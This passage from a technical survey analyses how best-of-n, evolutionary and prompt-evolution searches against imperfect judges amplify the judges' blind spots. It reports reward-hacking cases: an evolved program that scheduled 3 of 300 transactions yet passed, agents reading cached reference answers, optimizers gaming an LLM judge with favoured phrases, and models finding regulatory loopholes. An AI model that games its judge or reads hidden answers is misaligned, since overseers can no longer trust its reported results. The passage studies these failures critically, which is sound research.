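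Other adaptive searches can be further from the ideal. For example, cross-entropy refitting can stall, as it did with the Gaussian in the previous section. A language model that revises the best program so far isn't approximating a conditional distribution, so its search may be slower or faster than the calculation suggests. It is slower if the revisions are all near-copies of that program, but it can be faster if they combine ideas that the original request would almost never have produced together.

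### Five outputs and eight rounds

Wahi uses a small example to show how true quality changes under selection. A generator has five possible outputs:

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The judge is roughly right about the three common outputs and badly wrong about the two rare ones. For each output, let F be the probability that a single draw gives that output or one that scores lower. Best-of-n returns the output with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where G is the value of F for the next lower-scoring output. Wahi computes this for n up to 4,096. As n grows, average true quality rises from 0.3085 to a peak of about 0.680, then falls toward 0.100, the true quality of output e.

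An identity in *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) extends this example to adaptive search. *BOND* trains a language model to imitate its own best-of-N outputs, then repeats the process with the trained model. Taking the best of N draws from a best-of-N distribution is the same as taking the best of N² original draws, because each of the N draws is already the best of N. If every round replaces the proposal distribution with its own best-of-2 distribution, t rounds are equivalent to best-of-2ᵗ. The figures below apply this identity to Wahi's numbers, a calculation that appears in neither paper.

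| Round | Equivalent n | Average proxy score | Average true quality | Probability of e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 14.8% |
| 6 | 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 27.4% |
| 7 | 128 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 47.4% |
| 8 | 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 72.3% |

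In the first three rounds, selection mostly replaces a and b with c, so both columns rise. Then d takes over, with 58% of the probability by round 5, and e takes over after that. The proxy score rises in every round.

The saving in judge calls depends on how far the search goes. Suppose 20 draws were enough for each update. Adaptive search would then reach peak true quality in three rounds, using 60 calls, while independent sampling would match that average quality with eight calls by taking the best of eight. Adaptive search would first need fewer calls at round 8, with 160 against 256, but true quality would have collapsed by then. By round 20, it would need 400 calls against more than a million.

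### When a small sample loses the exploit

Twenty draws can't reproduce a distribution that contains an output as rare as e. The chance that e appears among the first 20 draws is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%. Suppose the search keeps the best two draws and sets each output's new probability to its share of that elite set. Then e gets probability zero in the other 90.5% of runs and can never be drawn again, like the frozen positions in the bit-string example.

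Later rounds can then only choose among outputs that survived the first. After a few rounds, this search almost always returns the best of its first 20 draws, no matter how many more calls it makes. The average true quality of its output is therefore 0.59, the same as for best-of-20.

With a budget of 160 calls, the comparison between methods looks like this:

- The ideal adaptive search, with eight exact updates, has an average true quality of 0.18.
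- Independent sampling, with n = 160, returns e in 55% of runs and averages 0.24.
- The search that refits to its observed elite set returns e in 9.5% of runs and averages 0.59.

The search with the crudest update overfits least here because it stops exploring early. Smoothing with α = 0.7 would keep a little probability on e for a few more rounds, but it would raise the chance of ever drawing e only to about 13%. If e were a real breakthrough, the unsmoothed search would still miss it in nine runs out of ten.

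### Scores that lead to the region

The outputs in Wahi's example have no similarity structure, so a good score for c doesn't help a search find e. Adaptive search helps most when candidates similar to the current best are more likely than others to score higher.

Suppose a search must find one target string of 20 bits. If the judge returns the number of matching bits, the search can start from any string, flip each bit in turn and keep the flips that raise the score. It finds the target within 21 calls. If the judge instead returns 1 for the target and 0 for every other string, a search that never repeats a string needs about 524,000 calls on average, whatever order it tries the 1,048,576 strings in. Independent random draws, which can repeat, need about 1,049,000. With this second judge, remembering past candidates halves the average number of calls, but adapting to their scores doesn't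 reduce it further.

Scores can also lead away from the target. Suppose the judge returns the number of zeros in a 20-bit string, except that it gives 21 to the string of all ones. A search that flips single bits will climb to all zeros and stay there, because flipping any one bit lowers the score. Independent sampling still has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding all ones on each draw, so the adaptive search is worse for this target. If the high score for all ones is a blind spot in the judge, getting stuck keeps the search from exploiting it.

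Subset simulation has the same requirement. If Zuev's simulations reported only whether the structure failed, every sample in the early batches would tie and the method would have no top tenth to keep. A search has the same problem when its judge only passes or fails a single case. A test suite with many cases, or a judge that grades several qualities separately, gives partial credit. This helps the search find real improvements, but it can also guide the search toward an exploit that earns partial credit.

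### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that better performance on one class of problems comes with worse performance on another. Their best-known result says that all searches perform equally well on average, under these assumptions:

- There are finitely many candidates and finitely many possible scores.
- The search is a black-box method that never scores the same candidate twice and chooses the next one using only past candidates and their scores.
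- The performance measure depends only on the sequence of scores found.
- The average gives equal weight to every possible way of assigning scores to candidates.

The last assumption matters most. If every assignment of scores to candidates is equally likely, the scores seen so far carry no information about any other candidate, so the next score has the same distribution whichever new candidate the search picks.

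*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes a sharper version. Search methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely scoring functions exactly when the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always gives another function in the set. The all-or-nothing judges from the last example form such a set, with one function for each possible target, because shuffling only moves the 1 to a different string. The judges that count matching bits do not, because most shuffles destroy the pattern in which strings near the target score higher. Some search methods can therefore outperform others on average across the judges that count matching bits.

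Best-of-n doesn't quite fit the assumptions of the no-free-lunch theorem, because independent draws can repeat. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that revisiting candidates breaks the condition the theorem needs. The difference is small when repeats are rare, but not when the generator has only five possible outputs.

*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) gives the standard objection that the set of all possible functions includes a huge number of unnatural ones that would never come up in practice. Real judges usually give similar scores to similar candidates, so the theorem is no reason to expect adaptive search to fail on them. But *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that the theorem matters mainly because it shows that a search that does well on one set of functions must do correspondingly badly on the rest.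 Adaptive search can therefore save judge calls only if the changes it makes to candidates suit the way scores vary under those changes. The theorem also concerns only the proxy score, and a search that fits the judge well may fit the judge's errors equally well.

### Why a blind spot can come first

In Wahi's example, true quality improves before it collapses because the best real output is 32 times as common as the worst exploit. Swapping the base probabilities of c and e makes the blind spot the wider region, so selection reaches it first and most of the improvement disappears. Average true quality then starts at 0.18, peaks at 0.26 after two rounds and falls.

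Wahi's second judge even scores the most common output, a, at 0.90, although that output is worthless. Keeping the draw this judge scores highest lowers average true quality from 0.31 to 0.18 with two draws, and to 0.05 with four.

A local search can also reach a blind spot first because the blind spot is closer to the incumbent. If an exploit is a few small edits away and a real improvement takes a complete rewrite, a search that edits the incumbent will probably find the exploit first. This distance doesn't affect best-of-n, because each draw starts from scratch and only the base probabilities matter.

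Exploiting a judge's blind spot can also take fewer judge calls than making real improvements. Suppose half of the proposed edits add a phrase that the judge overrates, one in twenty fixes a real fault, and each phrase or fix raises the score by one point. A loop that accepts every edit that raises the score will add about ten phrases for every fault it fixes, until it runs out of phrases that raise the score. Selecting the best of ten edits makes this worse if a phrase is worth two points and a fix is still worth one. A real fix appears in about 40% of such rounds, but 99.9% of rounds include at least one phrase, which scores higher than any fix.

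None of these three properties is the same as KL divergence from the original generator. In Wahi's example of three worthless outputs, from the first section, the larger shift reduced the average overestimate, while the smaller one increased it. Wahi uses these shifts to compare two classes of output distributions, each containing the original and one shifted version. The class with the larger shift, about twenty times the size of the other, has the smaller worst-case error (0.33 against 0.40) because its error is largest at the original distribution.

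Ranking two classes is justified when one contains the other, because the larger class then includes every exploit in the smaller one. But Wahi distinguishes between the exploits a class contains and those a search finds within its budget. A search over the larger class may miss an exploit that a more focused search finds quickly.

A very tight limit on KL divergence does give some protection. If the judge's errors all lie in an interval of width M, Wahi shows that moving d nats from the original distribution changes the average overestimate by at most M√(d/2). At 0.02 nats, the change is at most a tenth of M. At 2 nats, the bound equals M, which is already the largest possible change, so the limit no longer helps. The best-of-n bound on KL divergence passes 2 nats at n = 20, and the ideal staged search passes 2 nats in its first round.

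### Experiments at equal budgets

In recent experiments on program search, adaptation helped on some tasks but not others. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Every method received 64 proposals from Claude Haiku 4.5 in each of ten runs. The evolutionary search drew 16 initial programs, then made twelve rounds of four revisions. Its best score kept rising throughout, while prompting without feedback gained little after the first few draws. These scores come from the same 16 network traces that guided the search, so they compare the methods only on the proxy score.

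*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found no such advantage for purpose-built evolutionary systems. In every setting, at least one of two simple baselines matched or beat the evolutionary system on the same budget. One baseline sampled programs independently, and the other conditioned new samples on some of the earlier programs that had run successfully. The second is a simple form of adaptive search, so the result is evidence against complex evolutionary systems more than against adaptation.

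The most detailed comparison is in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026). They replayed 600 logged runs with gpt-5-mini, 40 for each combination of three evolutionary strategies and five tasks. Each run had 200 proposals. The baseline was 8,000 programs per task, drawn independently from the task description alone. The judge scores each proposed program, so equal numbers of proposals mean roughly equal numbers of judge calls.

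| Task | Evolution ÷ independent sampling, equal proposals | Evolution ÷ independent sampling, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Planning data broadcasts | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling language-model requests | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ranges cover the three strategies, after Oved and colleagues removed invalid programs from both sides. With the same number of judge calls, evolution has a clear advantage only on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points to be placed in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. They attribute this to a long path of improvements, where editing a good program keeps producing better ones. The judge for this task checks the answer itself, and they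 found no exploits there, so the gain is in true quality.

The right budget depends on whether judging or generating text takes more resources. An evolutionary proposal used about 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent sample, because the request included the current program and part of the search history. If a person or a slow simulation does the judging, the number of judge calls matters more, so the column for equal proposals is the relevant one. If generating text takes more resources, independent sampling should get more attempts. But independent sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks while evolution was still improving, so Oved and colleagues treat evolution's margins as lower bounds.

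The margins also depend on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the equal-token advantage was 17 to 26% on the Heilbronn problem and 1 to 7% on circle packing, similar to the earlier results. With gemini-2.5-flash, the advantage was 53 to 59% on the broadcast task, where gpt-5-mini had shown almost none.

Before the audit, the largest advantage in the study was a factor of 5.06 on transaction scheduling. The winning program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, but the judge accepted the result. When Oved and colleagues reran the programs and required all 300 transactions, the factor fell to 1.02 at equal tokens. Selection also spread the exploit. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced.

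This experiment gives much stronger evidence that selection multiplies an exploit once a run has found it than that adaptive search finds blind spots sooner. The fivefold lead does imply that none of the 8,000 independent programs scored as high. But only 3 of the 120 evolutionary runs on this task ended with the exploit, after 24,000 proposals in total. If each proposal from either method had the same chance of finding it, about 1 in 8,000, the independent samples would still have missed it 37% of the time.

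The audit also mainly checked validity. It could show that a schedule left out transactions, but a program can include all 300 and still be worse than its score suggests. Rerunning the programs did not expose some exploits. The broadcast judge calculated a plan's cost from network data that the program supplied, so a program that supplied false data got the same low cost every time. Oved and colleagues caught these cases only by comparing the supplied data with the real network.

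Running several searches from different starting points combines the two approaches. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested many ways of dividing a fixed budget between more runs and longer runs. The best division changed with the task, the strategy and the total budget, and on one task the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty. In Wahi's five-output example, a small first round happens to protect against returning e, and restarts would remove that protection. Keeping the highest-scoring result from eight runs with 20 first draws each would amount to taking the best of 160 draws, and the chance of returning e would rise from 9.5% to 55%.

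## Evolving prompts against a language-model judge

In a prompt search, a language model writes the candidates, so the proposal distribution depends on what goes into the model's request. Write q(x | c) for the probability that the model writes prompt x when the request contains material c. If the search chooses material cᵢ with probability wᵢ, the next candidate comes from the mixture

Σ wᵢ q(x | cᵢ).

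The judge's scores can affect this mixture in two ways. They can change the weights, so that high-scoring prompts more often become *parents*, which the model rewrites or combines into *offspring*. They can also be added to the material, as numbers or as written criticism beside each parent.

### Selection without feedback

Choosing parents by score can greatly change a population of prompts, even if the model that rewrites them never sees a score. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts. For 25 rounds, these agents answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers chose one of the five most profitable survivors and had the same model rewrite that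 survivor's prompt for a new agent. They asked the model for variation without mentioning scores or payment rules.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy over ten runs rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, each output token cost one unit and wrong answers cost nothing. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Agents in that market that wrote less also got fewer answers right (correlation 0.82). A judge that rewards brevity could reduce accuracy in the same way, even if no model in the loop were trying to exploit the judge.

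The rewriting model's biases can also change the prompts. In a control, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but if real, it would equal about half of the gain in the market that penalised errors. A language model asked for "variation" may tend to add advice about careful working, whereas Gaussian noise around a parent has no preferred direction. Without a random-selection control, a rising score in a prompt search is therefore weak evidence that selection caused the rise.

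### Crossover and survival in EvoPrompt

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, had GPT-3.5 carry out the operations of a genetic algorithm on prompts. The starting population mixes prompts written by people with prompts written by a language model. With a population of N, each round has four steps:

1. Selection: draw two parents for each new prompt. A prompt with score sᵢ has probability sᵢ/Σsⱼ of becoming a parent.
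2. Crossover: GPT-3.5 combines the two parents into one prompt.
3. Mutation: GPT-3.5 changes parts of the combined prompt.
4. Survival: score the N new prompts on a development set, pool them with the N old ones and keep the best N.

The model is given the parents' wording but not the cases they failed. Most of the selection pressure comes from the survival step. A prompt that scores 50 is only 11% more likely to become a parent than one that scores 45. Adding 100 points to every score would cut that advantage to 3%, so parent selection depends on the scale of the scores, unlike the rank-based methods above. When Guo and colleagues chose parents at random instead, accuracy on a five-way sentiment task fell only from 49.9% to 48.7%.

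The second version follows *differential evolution*, a method for optimizing vectors. It takes a vector a, adds a scaled difference between two others to get a + F(b − c), and mixes the result with a base vector x. The mixture replaces x only if it scores higher. For prompts, GPT-3.5 finds the parts where two prompts differ, rewrites those parts, combines them with the best prompt so far, and mixes the result with the base prompt.

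The mutation changes only wording that differs between the two prompts, on the theory that shared wording has probably helped both survive. When Guo and colleagues let the model mutate everything, accuracy on a task of separating subjective from objective sentences fell from 75.6% to 69.9%. But the search will also tend to preserve a phrase that survived in both prompts because the judge overrates it, much as a cross-entropy refit freezes a bit on which the elite strings agree.

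The small model Alpaca-7b followed the prompts on seven classification datasets, with test sets that did not guide the search. It averaged 71.1% with human-written instructions and 73.8% with APE, an earlier method that mainly samples new prompts and keeps the good ones. The genetic version raised the average to 76.3%, and differential evolution reached 77.1%. The evidence from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, is weaker because Guo and colleagues drew the development cases from the test set. On those tasks, the genetic version gained an average of 2.5 points and differential evolution gained 3.5.

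The starting population also matters. On the sentiment task, the genetic version reached 49.6% when it started from the ten best available prompts and 47.8% when it started from the ten worst, so recombining and rewriting weak prompts did not fully make up for the worse start.

Two other designs date from the same month, September 2023. OPRO, by Yang and colleagues, includes earlier prompts and their scores in the request, so the model can look for what distinguishes the good ones. Promptbreeder, by Fernando and colleagues, evolves both the candidate prompts and the instructions the model follows to mutate them.

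### Reflection and a varied pool in GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, put written criticism into the request. Their method works on systems with one or more language-model modules, each with its own prompt. It divides the available cases into a feedback set, from which the model learns, and a selection set, which only supplies scores. Each round goes as follows:

1. Pick a candidate from the pool and run it on three cases from the feedback set.
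2. Record the modules' reasoning and outputs, the scores, and any text the scorer produces, such as a compiler error or a list of unmet requirements.
3. Give these records and the current prompt of one module to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
4. Run the revised system on the same three cases and discard it unless its score improves.
5. Score a surviving revision on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

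When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

Three cases make a weak filter. If parent and offspring each have a 50% chance of passing any case, independently, the offspring outscores its parent in 34% of comparisons despite being no better. The selection set, which had between 45 and 300 cases in the experiments, is a stricter test, but it uses most of GEPA's *rollouts* (single runs of the system on one case, followed by scoring).

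A simple search would always revise the candidate with the best average. GEPA instead looks for candidates that achieve the highest score on at least one case, and removes any that another candidate *dominates*, meaning that the other is at least as good on every case and better on at least one. It then picks among the rest in proportion to the number of cases on which each is best or tied for best. This small example shows the effect:

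| Prompt | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A dominates C, so GEPA drops C. A leads on three cases and B on one, so GEPA revises A three times in four and B one time in four. A search based only on average scores would abandon B, even though only B's instructions solve case 4.

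On four tasks with the language model Qwen3 8B, this rule improved on the unoptimised system by an average of 12.4 points. Always revising the best candidate gave a gain of 6.1 points, and keeping the top four gave 5.1. Agrawal and colleagues found that when the search always revised the best candidate, it improved quickly and then used the rest of its budget on failed attempts to refine one prompt.

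The rule may have a drawback when the judge makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly passed B on case 4, B would still get a quarter of the revisions. GEPA wouldn't return B itself because its average is low, but an offspring could combine B's exploit with instructions that work on other cases.

### What written feedback reveals

A score measures how well a prompt did, but it doesn't identify the fault. Suppose an answer must meet six requirements and the scorer returns 0 if any of them fails. A score of 0 could then come from any of 63 sets of failures, while a message that lists the unmet requirements leaves only one.

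Agrawal and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require information from several documents. The system searches once, summarises what it found and then searches again. The starting prompt for the second search contained little more than a request for a query. During optimisation, the feedback listed the relevant documents the system had not yet found. The final prompt contains a warning that the first search often covers only one of the things the question is about, and an instruction to search for connected documents instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the summary describes a song and the question is about the album, the system should search for the album. With GPT-4.1 mini, test accuracy rose from 38% to 69%.

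Writing and reading criticism can also take far fewer tokens than evaluation. In a run on 100 contract cases, Wahi measured about 15,000 tokens for diagnosing, revising and reviewing a prompt, and about 45 million for running the evaluation suite. When each proposal needs a full suite of tests, a longer request is worthwhile if it prevents even one bad proposal.

But written feedback can reveal information about the judge as well as the task. Suppose a judge rewards one of 200 possible phrases. A search that tries the phrases one at a time needs about 100 scored rewrites on average to find it. If the judge's written verdict identifies the missing phrase, the next rewrite can include it. GEPA's request tells the model to put "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" into the new prompt. A few failures may not be enough for the model to distinguish facts about the task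 from details of the particular cases or the judge's preferences.

Wahi points out that a rule's wording may not show whether it will generalize. A limit on contract length could come from a published standard, or the optimizer could have inferred it from three failed cases that happened to exceed it. The two rules could be identical, but only the one from the standard has a reason to hold on new contracts.

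Wahi's contract system, mentioned in the first section, is the clearest example of a search that learned the judge's preferences. The optimizer opened every reason with a stock introduction full of favoured terms, which raised the pass rate for reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not improve the agent's precision at finding defects. The model that diagnosed failed cases saw the judge's verdicts on them, so this written feedback may have exposed the favoured terms. No comparison run used scores alone, so it is unclear how much the verdicts helped.

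Some of the new passes may also be corrections of earlier wrong rejections. Wahi describes a case where the same kind of judge rejected a sound explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. If that happened often, more than 23.1% of the explanations were good to begin with, and adding the phrase corrected some of the verdicts. The increase would still be a misleading measure of progress.

The sample was probably tiny, because the suites that graded written reasons had at most 19 cases each. If both pass rates come from one such suite, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13 and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15, so the two rates would cover different numbers of cases.

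### Wrong scores that steered a search

Wahi's other incidents had simpler causes than a language model's subtle preferences. In one early loop, the search optimized the instructions for a judge that rates code from 1 to 5. It scored each version by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its ratings and the reference ratings. The optimizer once replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The model then returned free text without the expected fields, and the evaluation software silently entered a 3 for every missing rating. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the search promoted the placeholder. A human audit caught the mistake.

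This can happen because a constant guess near the middle of the scale often has a low mean error. If people rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, a judge that always answers 3 has a mean error of 0.5. A judge that scores every program one point too high has a mean error of 1, although it ranks the programs perfectly. Minimising this error would favour the constant judge, which is useless for choosing between programs.

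A faulty label caused a different failure. A script that imported human reviews marked a clause as compliant whenever a certain string was missing from the metadata, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation, so one agreement without mandatory tax clauses was labeled "compliant". The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge, relying on the label, counted this as a false alarm, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Written diagnosis may have made the damage worse, because a model that reads about the supposed failure can identify the rules behind it and delete them in one step, which a random rewrite would rarely do.

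In early runs without a sealed workspace, agents could also read cached results that contained the reference answers. The pass rate on a contract suite of 47 cases was 100%, but fell to 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools. The perfect score revealed the problem because one test case was faulty and no agent could have passed it honestly.

The judge's own instructions also overfitted. After tuning on 15 software directories, the code judge exactly matched the reference rating on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of all 54 directories. If the 54 include the tuning set, the judge matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of this gap may come from the labels, since the tuning set was apparently the 15 directories rated by engineers rather than by a model. Wahi gives the size of the tuning set as 10 in one passage.

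The last version of the judge still did better than the original, matching 28 of the 54 ratings instead of 25. It appears to be the version that reached 80% agreement on the tuning set. All six successive versions matched between 23 and 28. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric had brought no gain, and the last round left the rubric alone and made the judge write its reasons before its score. A difference of three ratings in a single run could be chance, so the result is better evidence that the tuning score was too optimistic than that the change helped.

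All of this comes from one developer's report on a private system, which outsiders cannot rerun. Every model belonged to the same proprietary family. The suites had 9 to 100 cases each, most had fewer than 20, and the pass rates come from single runs. Wahi collected failures while building the system and did not search for them systematically, so the report shows that they happened in practice but not how common they are.

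### Gains on held-out cases

Other prompt searches have produced gains that carried over to new cases. Agrawal and colleagues compared one such search, GEPA, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that updates the model's weights, on six benchmarks. The scores below are for Qwen3 8B on test cases that neither method used during optimisation. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Unoptimised | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
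|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise constraints) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking personal data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
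| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |

GEPA improved on the unoptimised system in all six tests and beat GRPO in five. With GPT-4.1 mini, it raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts that GEPA had evolved with Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points without any changes, so they probably hadn't just fitted one model's quirks.

In the same experiments, two versions of GEPA did worse than the original prompt on IFBench, which tests kinds of constraints that do not appear in its training data. The version that always revised the best candidate scored 30.4, and one that sometimes merged two candidates scored 28.2, compared with 36.9 for the original prompt. Each search starts with the original prompt in its pool and returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection set, so both returned prompts must have scored at least as well as the original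 on that set. Chance may explain part of the drop, since there were only 294 test cases. Agrawal and colleagues blame the merging version's poor results on how the search divided its budget and when it tried to merge candidates.

The six benchmarks mostly score outputs against known answers, relevant documents or explicit constraints. PUPA comes closest to judging quality, because its score combines response quality with the amount of personal information leaked. GEPA's gains are therefore good evidence that prompt evolution can avoid overfitting to test cases, but they provide much less evidence about systematic errors in a language-model judge.

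Wahi's largest suite has the same limitation, although its judge was a language model. It contained 100 contract-editing cases, 81 for training and 19 held out. One optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones. Wahi considers it unlikely that the two rates rose together by coincidence, and treats this as the only result in the study that supports a claim of generalisation.

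The training gain was nine cases and the held-out gain was two. Rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the result by at most one case, so the held-out gain is slightly more than the usual variation and is some evidence that the new prompt was not just fitted to its training cases. But the same judge graded both groups, so the gain could come from better contract editing or from wording that the judge scores highly. A human review of the 19 held-out answers before and after optimisation would have been a better test.

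### Prompt evolution compared with reinforcement learning

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested several searches on a different kind of imperfect score. They built simulated settings from 32 real regulations with gaps, leaving out the amendments that later closed those gaps. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which proposed the strategies, was given the rules and the scoring criteria but was not asked to look for gaps. Gemini-3-flash then translated each strategy into a fixed set of simulated actions and computed a score from the outcome.

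Every search had the same rollout budget:

- Best-of-n used the whole budget in one round, without feedback.
- Iterative prompting kept the model fixed and added a growing list of forbidden strategies to its request.
- EvoPrompt used crossover and mutation on a population.
- Reinforcement learning received the same growing list and also updated the model's weights.

*Recall* is the share of the missing amendments that match at least one discovered strategy, averaged over the 32 settings. *Precision* is the share of a method's strategies that match an amendment.

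| Method | Recall, first strategy | Recall, all strategies | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 33.75% | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Iterative prompting | 31.87% | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| EvoPrompt | 43.44% | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.37% | 61.25% | 90.85% |

EvoPrompt's first strategy did better than best-of-n's, but the two methods had almost the same recall by the end. Iterative prompting found fewer gaps than independent sampling, even though it adapted to earlier results. The experiment therefore suggests that an evolutionary search may find the first errors in a score sooner, without finding more of them on the same budget. Reinforcement learning found the most, but it used more computation for the same number of rollouts because it also had to update weights.

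Liu and colleagues also asked models directly to find gaps, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured only refusals in this test, so there is no recall figure to compare with the searches. The models mainly refused openly harmful requests and rarely refused when simply asked to maximise a score.

Gemini-3-flash also judged which strategies matched an amendment. Its verdicts agreed with the human ones on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, so the recall figures are probably close to correct, but a difference of a few points between methods could come from matching errors. On a four-point scale, it rated EvoPrompt's strategies the most severe (2.95, compared with 1.93 for reinforcement learning) but much less feasible (1.91, compared with 2.80). Liu and colleagues think EvoPrompt's strategies were rated so severe because they included invented, implausible details. A search that scored strategies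 on severity alone would have favoured those details.

Reinforcement learning beat prompt evolution in this experiment, whereas GEPA beat reinforcement learning on five of six benchmarks. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks, models and reinforcement-learning setups were different. GEPA also gives its model written accounts of failures, while EvoPrompt's original design only gives the model parent prompts to recombine. Running both methods on the same tasks, with and without the written feedback, could measure how much of GEPA's advantage comes from that feedback.

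## Searching the starting noise of a diffusion model

A prompt search draws its candidates from a language model, whose distribution is hard to write down. An image diffusion model starts from standard Gaussian noise, so simple arithmetic shows which noise samples a search can reach. This setting also allows a direct test of a claim researchers have often made about noise search, that local search overfits less than best-of-n.

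### One noise tensor, one image

At each step, a diffusion model's network estimates the noise in a partly noisy image, and a sampler uses the estimate to remove some of it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, give the step for DDIM, a common deterministic sampler:

x_{t−1} = α_{t−1} · (x_t − σ_t ε)/α_t + σ_{t−1} ε.

Here x_t is the partly noisy image at step t, α_t and σ_t are the amounts of finished image and noise in it, and ε is the network's noise estimate. The fraction is the current estimate of the finished image. The sampler mixes this estimate with a smaller amount of ε and repeats the step.

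This formula is deterministic, so if the prompt and settings stay the same, the same starting tensor always produces the same image. A search can therefore choose an image by choosing its starting noise. A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so one starting tensor can produce many images. A search using such a sampler would have to store the later noise too, or accept a different score each time it regenerates a candidate.

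### Random search, zero-order search and search over paths

Ma and colleagues compare three ways to search for good noise. *Random search* is best-of-n with independent noise tensors as the candidates.

*Zero-order search* stays local:

1. Draw one noise tensor, called the pivot.
2. Draw N tensors at a fixed distance λ from the pivot.
3. Generate an image from each and score it.
4. Make the highest-scoring tensor the new pivot and return to step 2.

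*Search over paths* works on half-finished images:

1. Draw N noise tensors and denoise each down to a chosen noise level.
2. Make M copies of each partly noisy image and add different fresh noise to each copy.
3. Denoise the copies by slightly more than the amount of noise just added.
4. Score the copies and keep the best N. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left, then return the highest-scoring image.

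Judges are meant to score clean images, so in step 4 they score a one-step estimate of the finished image. Progress can be slow. With Ma and colleagues' settings, each cycle adds 0.78 units of noise and removes 0.81, a net reduction of 0.03.

They measure budgets in evaluations of the diffusion network. Their main text-to-image model, FLUX.1-dev, uses 30 evaluations per image, so a budget of 2,880 allows 96 images in random search, or 48 rounds of zero-order search with two neighbours each. On ImageNet, the judge scores drafts made with 50 evaluations and the search then regenerates the winner with 250, so the judge never scores the final image.

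### Keeping the noise Gaussian

Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes a 512-by-512 image from a tensor of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. The square of each number averages 1, so the tensor's norm, or length, is close to √16,384 = 128. The norm's standard deviation is only about 0.7, so nearly every draw has a norm between 125 and 131. Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms*, call this thin layer the Gaussian shell.

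Averaging two good noise tensors is a poor way to combine them because it halves the variance of each number and shrinks the norm from about 128 to 128/√2, or about 90.5. That is more than 50 standard deviations below the typical norm and far outside what the model saw in training. Checking the probability density wouldn't reveal the problem. A Gaussian's density is highest at zero, so the average has a higher density than either parent, and random draws miss that region only because it has so little volume.

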